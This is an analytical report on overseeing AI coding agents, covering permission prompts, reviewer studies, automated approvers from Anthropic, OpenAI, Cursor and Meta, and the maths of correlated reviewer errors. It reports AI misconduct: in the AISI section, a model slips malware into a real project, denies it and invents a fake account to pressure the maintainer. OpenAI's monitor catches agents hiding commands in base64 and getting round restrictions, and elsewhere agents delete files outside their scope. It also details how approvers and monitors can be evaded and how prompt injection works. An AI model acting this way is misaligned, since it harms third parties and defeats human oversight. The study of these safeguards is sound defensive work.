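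Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off, so without a machine approver, those users would realistically have no approver.

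### Reviewing finished work

Permission prompts may be an unfair test of human judgment because they show so little and come so often. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave people a fairer test. Its 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent and could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, with a comment that explained the fault. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

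Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. That is much higher than 13.6%, but the two figures measure different things, and defects were far more common here than they probably are in ordinary work. Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so few of the misses came from people who didn't check at all. But in 23 tasks they only did something general, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily reveal this defect, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a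 charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that showed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and failed to see what it meant.

Participants who recognised a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so careful review alone would take less than 10.8 minutes. Still, if each of the 60 escalated requests in the earlier example took ten minutes, the organisation would need ten reviewers instead of the half a reviewer first estimated.

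Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents, by contrast, made no detectable difference, which suggests that people don't become good overseers just by using agents a lot. If programming is the skill that matters, the loss of skill that Bainbridge described would make people worse reviewers.

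Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. One said that failing a task he had felt sure about made him suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive. The study was also limited because the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and some defects were much harder than others, with success rates between 8% and 75%.

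Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed experienced developers who use agents outside the laboratory. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they noticed it going wrong, some found it easier to restart it with a new prompt than to correct it. They put most of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and took shortcuts to keep the review manageable. They assumed the agent had done what its plan said, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

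The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations, and some of them are reasonable. Passing tests are good evidence if the tests are good, and one developer argued that people should review the tests instead of the code. But tests can miss a defect when they don't cover the requirement that the agent got wrong, as with the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, which were designed to pass the checks. One developer still read and approved every line for serious work, because colleagues would rely on him to know what the code did, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews date from July and August 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks. Agents now work for much longer without a break, so there is more to review and probably more temptation to skim.

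### A malicious change that people stopped

People do sometimes catch what matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes one case in its *Incident Report* (August 2026). In the test, agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

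In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose maintainer had to approve it before it could take effect. Reuters (2026) later identified the project as a network scanner called myNetwork and found that Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to, had noticed the hidden malware and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, then created a second account, posing as a German engineer, to agree with itself and press the maintainer to accept. Demir began to doubt his accusation, but Anthropic's Claude chatbot confirmed his suspicion when he asked it, and he did not withdraw his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons."

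AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. AISI's own staff were slower than Demir. They discovered the unsanctioned behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The test itself had no live monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October, and that Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment".

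One success can't show how often people succeed, and nobody knows how many malicious changes maintainers have accepted. But the circumstances were very different from those of Anthropic's testers. Demir had a single change to review, as much time as he wanted and no task of his own that depended on approving it. He hadn't just clicked through 50 harmless prompts. He also had a second opinion from software, and somebody else warned the maintainer. Anyone could read the proposed change, so the person who caught it didn't have to be the person in charge of approving it, whereas permission prompts appear only on the developer's own screen.

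### Designing for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to create favourable circumstances deliberately. They argue that agent software suits the agent's needs, and that developers should give the human overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. The software could prompt reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state which assumption an approval rests on. It could also show related actions together, which would help reviewers recognise chains of actions that they can't see when they check each action separately. The paper also proposes that employers give reviewers breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them regularly practise doing the work without AI, and choose reviewers who gain nothing from approving an action.

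Careless approvals may also affect what agents learn. Developers often train models on people's reactions, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make later reviewers even less careful. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but it could arise without bad intent if developers mistake approval for evidence of good work.

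Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to keep up. In *Looks Fine to Me*, familiarity with agents didn't help, but people did better after they found out about their mistakes. That suggests people can adapt if somebody tells them what they missed, but ordinary approval prompts don't give that feedback.

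Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and displays are necessary but insufficient, because explanations can be wrong and tired people don't read them closely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that did little to improve accuracy, which supports this view. Nobody has demonstrated agents so well aligned that oversight is unnecessary, and the AISI incident came from one of the most advanced models of its time.

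It is not clear whether the proposals work. Most of them come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how they perform with agents. Extra friction might fail, as forced slowness did in the search experiments. Users may also dislike it, as Mitchell and colleagues concede. Employers could look for warning signs, such as review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, but that is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can wait before they click. Review time is a poor measure of diligence unless somebody also checks the decisions.

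Nearly all the proposals take reviewing time, which the organisation with 50 agents lacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. If the organisation gives its reviewers five minutes for each decision and has them review for 40 minutes in every hour, one reviewer can make eight decisions an hour, and software has to make the other 5,992.

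## Software that approves actions in place of people

Most of those 5,992 decisions would be easy, because agents spend much of their time reading files and running tests. In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic explained in March 2026, software replaces the user as approver. It decides the easy cases with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model. According to Soldani, new terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so many developers see permission prompts only if they choose to.

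### What auto mode reviews

The agent can read files, edit files in the project folder and run commands that a narrow standing rule permits without review. Anthropic exempts the edits because version control keeps the earlier text and the user can look through the changes later. The machine approver reviews everything else, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

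Auto mode ignores overly broad standing rules, such as those that let any Python program run, though Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules can't be complete. A narrow rule can also allow more than its author intended, such as a familiar command with a destructive option at the end. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a setting that sends every shell command to the approver, even those a rule would allow, which adds a short delay to each.

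File edits leave a larger gap. The approver reviews changes to the protected files listed in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which include Git's internal records, the scripts that run when a terminal opens and Claude Code's own settings. But other files in a project can matter just as much. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous operations tasks and recorded 253 actions that changed something. The approver never received 36.8% of these actions because they were edits inside the project. When the usual command for a clean-up job was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state. How much this matters in other projects depends on how often they contain such files.

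### A quick filter and a slower second look

The approver's quick filter and its slower reasoning stage receive the same text except for the final instruction. The filter outputs a single word. Processing the text a second time takes little computation because the servers can reuse nearly all the work from the first.

The slower stage reviews only the actions that the filter stopped, and it can release them. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. In Anthropic's tests of March 2026, the false-block rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4% and the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. Of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter stopped about 850, and the slower stage released all but about 40 of those. It released about 95% of the harmless actions it reviewed and about 11% of the dangerous ones, so it distinguishes between them fairly well even though the miss rate more than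 doubled. On 1,000 invented attempts to send confidential data to outsiders, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it rests on nine misses among 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.) The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Such overreach may well be hard for an approver to catch too.

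Even a false-block rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is bad. Among 10,000 actions, the approver would stop about eight of the ten bad ones and about 40 of the others, so five blocks in six would be false alarms. This is tolerable in auto mode because a block doesn't interrupt the user. The agent loses one attempt and usually finds another route.

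In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but didn't check whether the user's permission covered the action. For instance, it recognised that a command would overwrite a branch's history, but treated the user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change awaiting review) as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

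These figures describe the approver in March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default and has a much longer list of rules, some of which Anthropic added after outside testers attacked the approver.

### What the approver is allowed to read

The approver reads the user's messages, the agent's commands, and the project's standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md. It doesn't get the agent's explanations or the commands' output.

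Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could persuade the approver to make a bad decision. Before deleting something, an agent may write that the target is certainly its own, possibly by mistake rather than to deceive. Without that claim, the approver has to judge the deletion against what the user asked for.

The output is left out for a different reason, which is that web pages and files can contain **prompt injections**, instructions an attacker has planted for an agent to read and obey. An approver that never reads them can't be misled by them directly, and it can usually judge the agent's action without them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some web address. If the agent obeys, the approver will see a command that sends passwords to an address the user never mentioned. A separate program scans incoming content and adds a warning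 for the agent to anything that looks like an attack.

Anthropic also tested giving the approver other inputs. When the approver received the agent's text and the command output, it did worse on the set of overreaching actions, perhaps because a long transcript is harder to read and includes the agent's own view. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest bad actions of any version, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

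This design has a drawback that Anthropic accepts. If the agent asks to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the approver can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. The approver also can't determine which folder a command will delete if the folder is given as a variable whose value came from output the approver didn't receive. Current versions block such a command until the agent writes out the folder's path or the user names the folder.

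Anthropic has since given the approver back some facts. Before a command that could destroy unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the approver. The approver is also told whether an upload's destination is public or private. An organisation can add its own notes with a small program that runs after a command. Such a program could look up who owns a job, for example. These facts all come from software that the agent doesn't write, so the approver gets information without having to read the agent's argument for going ahead.

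When one agent delegates part of a task to another, the second agent receives the first one's instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent asked for would look authorized. The approver therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, reviews each of its actions, and reviews the whole series when it finishes. If that last check finds a problem, Claude Code attaches a warning to the results but still delivers them.

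### When a person gets control back

If the approver blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. According to Anthropic, auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. A user can also write a rule that always brings up a prompt, for instance before every upload to a shared server, and the approver can't answer that prompt for the user.

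The limit on repeated blocks matters because each new attempt gives the approver another chance to miss a forbidden action. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% after three attempts and about 98% after 20. Real attempts resemble one another, so an approver that has blocked one version will often block the next, and the agent has instructions not to work around a refusal. Still, the miss rate for a single action understates the danger from an agent that keeps trying.

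Unattended sessions have no user to ask. Claude Code originally ended such a session once it reached the limit. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This keeps a few false blocks from ending a long overnight job, but it also means that a misbehaving agent no longer has to stop at the limit.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, runs most commands in a **sandbox**, a restricted environment that limits which files a program can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes sandboxing and approval as separate controls that work together. The sandbox blocks some actions, and the approval process determines what happens when the agent asks to go beyond the sandbox's limits. With the standard settings, Codex can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, all without review.

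When a Codex agent asked to act outside its sandbox, it used to have to stop until the user answered. Since April 2026, users have been able to send these requests to Auto-review, a separate Codex agent that only approves or rejects them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. Auto-review handled the other 720, approving 713 and rejecting seven. After four of the rejections the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, a 240-fold difference that is close to OpenAI's rounder figure of about 200.

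In a larger sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%, so it rarely blocks actions that users would allow. This is much weaker evidence that the approvals were sound, because people also approve nearly everything, and some of the 0.9% that the software rejected may have been bad actions that a tired user had approved.

OpenAI used mostly invented cases to measure how often Auto-review catches actions it should block. It caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent overreached and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when injections that caused deletions and tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review let most of these through because it rated them as not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed with the ratings. That is a fair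 point, but it means the miss rate depends on who decides what should have been blocked.

Auto-review has more information than Anthropic's approver. It receives the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands, though not its private reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. This makes it more likely to identify whose job abc123 is, but also more exposed to manipulation by a persuasive agent or a hostile web page. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its request sound innocent or do the damage inside the sandbox.

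The agent's current turn ends after three rejections in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override a rejection for only one retry of that exact action, and Auto-review checks the retry and may still reject it.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar reviewer that can open files before it decides. It needs to do this because, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a command that runs a script may be safe or destructive depending on what the script contains. Their reviewer blocks around 4% of actions, and about 7% of conversations have at least one interruption. When they ran test cases repeatedly, the reviewer allowed some of them six times and blocked them four times. They usually took this inconsistency as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

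These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the products because they depend on which requests reach each reviewer. OpenAI's 1% and Cursor's 4% are shares of only the requests that the sandbox and standing rules have not already let through. A more permissive sandbox leaves mostly unusual requests, so the same reviewer would block a larger share.

### Ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target

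The companies' own tests found miss rates between about 1% and 17%. Yang and colleagues found much higher rates when they tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in November 2026. They ran each product on 128 tasks devised by Ji and colleagues, which involve cancelling jobs, restarting services, deleting old files and cleaning up branches. Each task has an answer key that lists the targets the agent may touch. The researchers also ran 244 cases with prompt injections, but could use them only to measure false blocks, because the agents took no out-of-scope actions that could be missed.

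In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key permitted the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the approver allowed it.

Across the operations tasks, the agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions, and the approvers allowed 54% to 93% of them. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions without carrying them out, once with the original request and once with a sentence that stated the authorization scope.

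| Product | Misses while the agent worked | False blocks while the agent worked | Misses on replay, original request | Misses on replay, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 80% | 20% |

Codex's approver blocked a larger share of acceptable actions (10%) than of out-of-scope ones (7%), as did Qwen Code's (31% and 20%). Claude Code's did slightly better, blocking 37% of acceptable actions and 46% of out-of-scope ones. None of these differences between the two rates is statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the approvers could distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones on these tasks.

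The table doesn't show which product is safest, because each approver judged its own agent's proposals. The approvers were also inconsistent. Claude Code's approver judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, switching to a stronger model reduced misses only where that model refused to give verdicts. When they sent the recorded requests to a stronger model from the same company, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Misses fell from ten to one for Claude Code because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when its approver gives no verdict. As a result, false blocks on the prompt-injection tasks rose from 23 to 134 of 224.

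More information about the targets didn't help much either. When nine language models judged the same recorded actions, giving them the commands' output raised the share of bad actions they missed from 58% to 62%. Also giving them each target's owner and status brought it to 59%. False blocks fell from 25% to 16%. With both additions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed fewer bad actions, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna missed more.

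This makes sense because, for 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that made the target off limits appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. An approver could learn that a file belongs to a colleague and still not know whether colleagues' files are off limits.

So the researchers stated the rule. For a clean-up task, the added sentence might permit the agent to delete only files in the development area that belong to the user alex and to the login component. It describes a filter and doesn't list the files. On the same recorded actions, misses fell from 67%–92% to 8%–26%. False blocks fell as well, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code and from 29% to 2% for Qwen Code. (Codex's fell from 10% to 3%, which could be chance.)

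The output of earlier commands helped the models only once they also knew the rule. The clearest case is cancelling a job by its number, because the command doesn't include the job's owner. The nine models missed 55% of the wrong cancellations under the original requests, 60% when they knew the rule but not the earlier output, and 4% when they had both. Anthropic's decision to withhold output therefore makes wrong actions measurably harder to catch. However, Yang and colleagues didn't put any prompt injections into the approvers' inputs, so their study doesn't show how much protection against them Anthropic would lose by restoring the output.

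Codex's remaining misses had another cause. Its approver rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is, and in effect it let a lower risk rating outweigh poor authorization. In one of the replays with the scope stated, it correctly gave a low authorization rating to 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, nearly always stating that the action was small or reversible.

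The sentence stating the scope, which had looked like a way to improve the approver, also changed what the agents did. When the three agents ran the 128 tasks again with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the approver had none to catch. Under the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with changes to things the agent shouldn't have touched.

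Yang and colleagues acknowledge limits to the study. The tasks are ambiguous by design, and there were only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code. The scope statements came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct, unlike those a busy user would write. Nobody tested partial or mistaken statements.

### How one approver can catch 89% and miss 54%

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. The tests of auto mode differ mainly in why the actions were wrong.

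| Test of auto mode | Why the approver should block the action | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data leaks (March 2026) | It sends confidential data to outsiders | 6% |
| Commands shown to paid testers (August 2026) | The command is plainly dangerous | 11% |
| Real overreach by agents (March 2026) | It goes beyond what the user asked for | 17% |
| Ambiguous operations tasks (Ji and colleagues) | It affects the wrong target or too many targets | 81% |
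| Ambiguous operations tasks (Yang and colleagues) | It affects a target outside an unstated limit | 54% |
| The same actions with the limit stated (Yang and colleagues) | It affects a target outside a stated limit | 8% |

The 81% miss rate from Ji and colleagues includes file edits that never reached the approver. Among the 160 actions that did, the miss rate was 70%. Ji and colleagues consider their result compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the workloads were so different. The studies that found 81% and 54% labelled actions differently, and the approver changed between spring and autumn, so the lower figure doesn't show that the approver improved.

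An approver can learn from general knowledge that a command that wipes a production database is dangerous, and Anthropic's approver has evidently learned to recognise many such commands. General knowledge is not enough to judge a command that cancels job 4312, because the command looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague. That judgement depends on what the user permitted, and an approver cannot apply a permission that nobody stated. Counting its approval as a miss in that case is correct by the answer key but a somewhat unfair measure of its performance.

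The approver could, however, notice that the permission is missing. Anthropic's original instructions told it to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user said otherwise. Applying that rule strictly in these tasks would have caught more bad actions, but it would also have blocked most of the good ones, because the agent had inferred those targets too. When the rule is absent, blocking and allowing are both guesses, so it is more sensible to ask.

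One well-chosen question at the start ("only your own files, or the whole team's?") would probably burden a user less than the prompts that auto mode has removed. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the scope is unclear, and their results suggest that this is the right time to ask, though they didn't measure how often agents would have to. The agents almost never went out of scope when the request named its target, but between 31% and 75% of requests led to an out-of-scope proposal when they gave only a range of tickets and didn't even say "my". Auto mode, however, nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

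Users can also state in advance what the agent may do. Anthropic lets them describe trusted servers and sensitive data in ordinary prose, and both the agent and the approver read the project's CLAUDE.md. A limit given in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", also applies, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the limit is lost if the message containing it is removed.

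### Code changes that no person reviews

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves finished code changes rather than just single commands. It merges them into the company's shared code, sometimes without anyone having read them. Engineers at Meta had always reviewed each other's changes. Over one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the amount of code in a typical change about doubled. Agents accounted for more than four fifths of the rise in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

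RADAR first checks where a change came from. Some changes come from a program that applies the same transformation everywhere. If engineers have approved the program, a language model doesn't need to review each change. Other changes come from an AI agent that follows a written recipe, for instance to remove unused code. A recipe qualifies only after 60 days without a production incident and with few reversals and few rejections by people, and a daily limit keeps it from overloading the system. A person always reviews changes to open-source code and to software covered by financial-reporting law.

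A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from recipes with a good record qualify if they are among the safest 50%, those from less established sources if they are among the safest 20%, and code written by people, by default, only if it is among the safest 5%. Finally, a language model reads the code. It can accept the change only if every part belongs to a list of safe categories, such as added tests or corrected comments, and if its confidence is at least eight out of ten. A single warning sign sends the change to a human reviewer. Even after approval, changes from automated sources wait for a while so that a person can object.

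By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. On its busiest days it reviewed 25,000. At five minutes per change, about 260 people would need a full working day to review that many. Engineers reversed changes merged by RADAR a third as often as other changes, and those merged by RADAR caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate.

RADAR receives the changes least likely to cause trouble and people get the rest, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't show that RADAR reviews code fifty times better than people do. In the paper's example, if the risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and these include 60% of the ones that cause incidents, the flagged changes cause incidents at six times the average rate and the remainder at less than half of it. This sorting alone creates a thirteenfold difference before the language model reviews any code. The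 rules about sources and recipes presumably widen it further.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random, and that unmeasured differences could affect the comparison. They also calculate the rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them. Meta could measure what human reviewers add by sending a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to people and comparing the number of incidents in the two halves. Incidents in this group are evidently rare, so the trial would need a great many changes, but Meta has enough. The closest existing evidence is the judgment of experts who reviewed the incidents and apparently concluded, based on a terse footnote, that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

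Meta has also loosened the system's limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The paper says that safety held up, but it gives only overall rates, without comparing the periods before and after. It also reports that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

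RADAR still has an advantage over an approver that has to work out what "old branches" meant. Its designers wrote down in advance which kinds of change it may accept, so it seldom has to infer what somebody permitted, and engineers can reverse most bad changes once they notice them. But it can't replace code review as a way for colleagues to learn how each other's code works. Adams and colleagues think little of this learning has been lost so far, because RADAR handles mostly routine changes, but they expect the loss may grow as it takes on more.

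## Using a second reviewer to check the first

An organisation can look for an approver's mistakes by having someone else review the same case. A second approver gets the user's request and the proposed action, and decides afresh whether the action should run. A meta-reviewer also gets the first decision and any reasons given for it, and judges whether that decision was sound.

In the case of the agent that wanted to delete the remote copies of some "old branches", the approver might allow it because the user asked for a clean-up. A second approver with the same instructions may well allow it too, leaving the organisation with two approvals and no sign that anything is wrong. A meta-reviewer who reads the first approver's reason can notice that the user never mentioned the server. But reasons can also persuade a reviewer to approve a bad action, which is why Anthropic withholds the agent's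 explanations from its approver. A sensible compromise is for the second reviewer to decide before seeing the first decision, then compare the two.

Meta-review takes several forms. Re-grading means judging past decisions again, with more time or better information. It can find bad actions that the first reviewer missed, but only after they have run. Reviewing disagreements takes less work. Two approvers judge every action, and someone looks only at the cases where they differ, so nobody reviews a mistake that both make. With escalation, a program sends the cases it rates most worrying to people, who decide whether it was right. They learn about its false alarms but never see the bad actions it rated harmless.

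*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a system for checking mathematical proofs that has the same gap. The researchers trained a model, the verifier, to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. Because the training rewarded only the score, the verifier could invent faults and still get full reward. So they trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults exist and justify the score, which is easier than finding faults from scratch. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier graded those reports, and the verifier had been trained to satisfy it. If the verifier finds no fault, the meta-verifier has nothing to check. The researchers therefore run the verifier many times and accept a proof only if no run finds a genuine fault, which works unless every run misses the same fault.

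### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents inside the company. The monitor received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's private reasoning, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. Most of this is first-order oversight, because the monitor judges what the agent did, regardless of who approved it. The people who read the flagged sessions check the monitor's verdicts, and when the monitor flags an action that an approver allowed, they can also check that approval.

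The monitor caught agents disguising commands in an encoding called base64 to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In a stranger case, an automated loop asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began answering with instructions of its own, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. It had found no sabotage and no scheming, in which an agent secretly works toward its own goals.

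OpenAI also compared the monitor with its employees. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, and more. But employees tend to report what is easy to notice, and a monitor probably finds the same things easy, so this is weak evidence that the monitor misses very little. Both could miss subtle misbehaviour. The people who handle escalations would miss it too, unless they also reviewed some sessions that the monitor had passed.

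A more basic worry is that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor agents that run on the same model or a closely related one. If such a model started scheming, it might not report itself. A researcher on the project accepted the concern and said that several monitors, including older models, read each session. He still preferred the most powerful models for most of the work, partly because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from an excessive focus on finishing the task. That choice is reasonable for catching overeager agents but weaker against collusion, because two models could make quite different ordinary mistakes and still both hide the same sabotage.

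Four months later, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests and added monitoring of an agent's full series of steps, or trajectory, before it restored limited access.

### How much a second reviewer adds

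Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the actions that should be blocked, and an action runs only if both allow it. If their misses are unrelated, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the bad actions get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both and the second reviewer is useless. For two reviewers who each miss a share *m*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* (rho) is the correlation of their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. To see where the formula comes from, write 1 for each bad action that a reviewer misses and 0 for each one that they catch. These numbers have variance *m*(1 − *m*), so a correlation of *ρ* gives the two reviewers a covariance of *ρm*(1 − *m*). The covariance is by definition the share that both miss minus *m*², the share they would both miss if independent. With *m* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5,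 both miss 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%.

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss if *ρ* = 0 | Both miss if *ρ* = 0.25 | Both miss if *ρ* = 0.5 | Both miss if *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.51% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 38% | 50% |

Correlation between reviewers' errors increases the miss rate by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of bad actions will together miss one in 10,000. With a correlation of only 0.25, they will miss about 26 times as many.

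The formula also gives the chance that the second reviewer misses a bad action that the first has missed, which is *m* + *ρ*(1 − *m*). In the example with *m* at 10% and *ρ* at 0.5, that chance is 55%. A second reviewer who catches 90% of all bad actions would therefore catch only 45% of those the first reviewer missed.

Reviewers seldom have equal miss rates. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for reviewers who miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂:

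*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The share of bad actions that both reviewers miss can never exceed the miss rate of the better reviewer. A second reviewer can therefore help by making different mistakes from the first or just by making fewer. Suppose the first misses 10% of bad actions. A second reviewer who misses 30%, independently of the first, brings the joint miss rate down to 3%. So does one who misses only 3%, even if the first misses all of those actions too.

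In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a machine approver judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. The machine missed 116 commands and the testers missed 910. The testers caught six of the machine's 116, so 110 got past both. If the misses had been independent, about 100 would have got past both (116 × 910 / 1,053), and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the machine caught but only 5% of those that it missed, which suggests that their mistakes were related. The most likely explanation is that some commands were harder than others for both people and software to recognize as dangerous. The correlation of about 0.09 understates this relationship, because the testers missed so many commands that it couldn't have been higher than about 0.14, even if they had missed every command that the machine missed.

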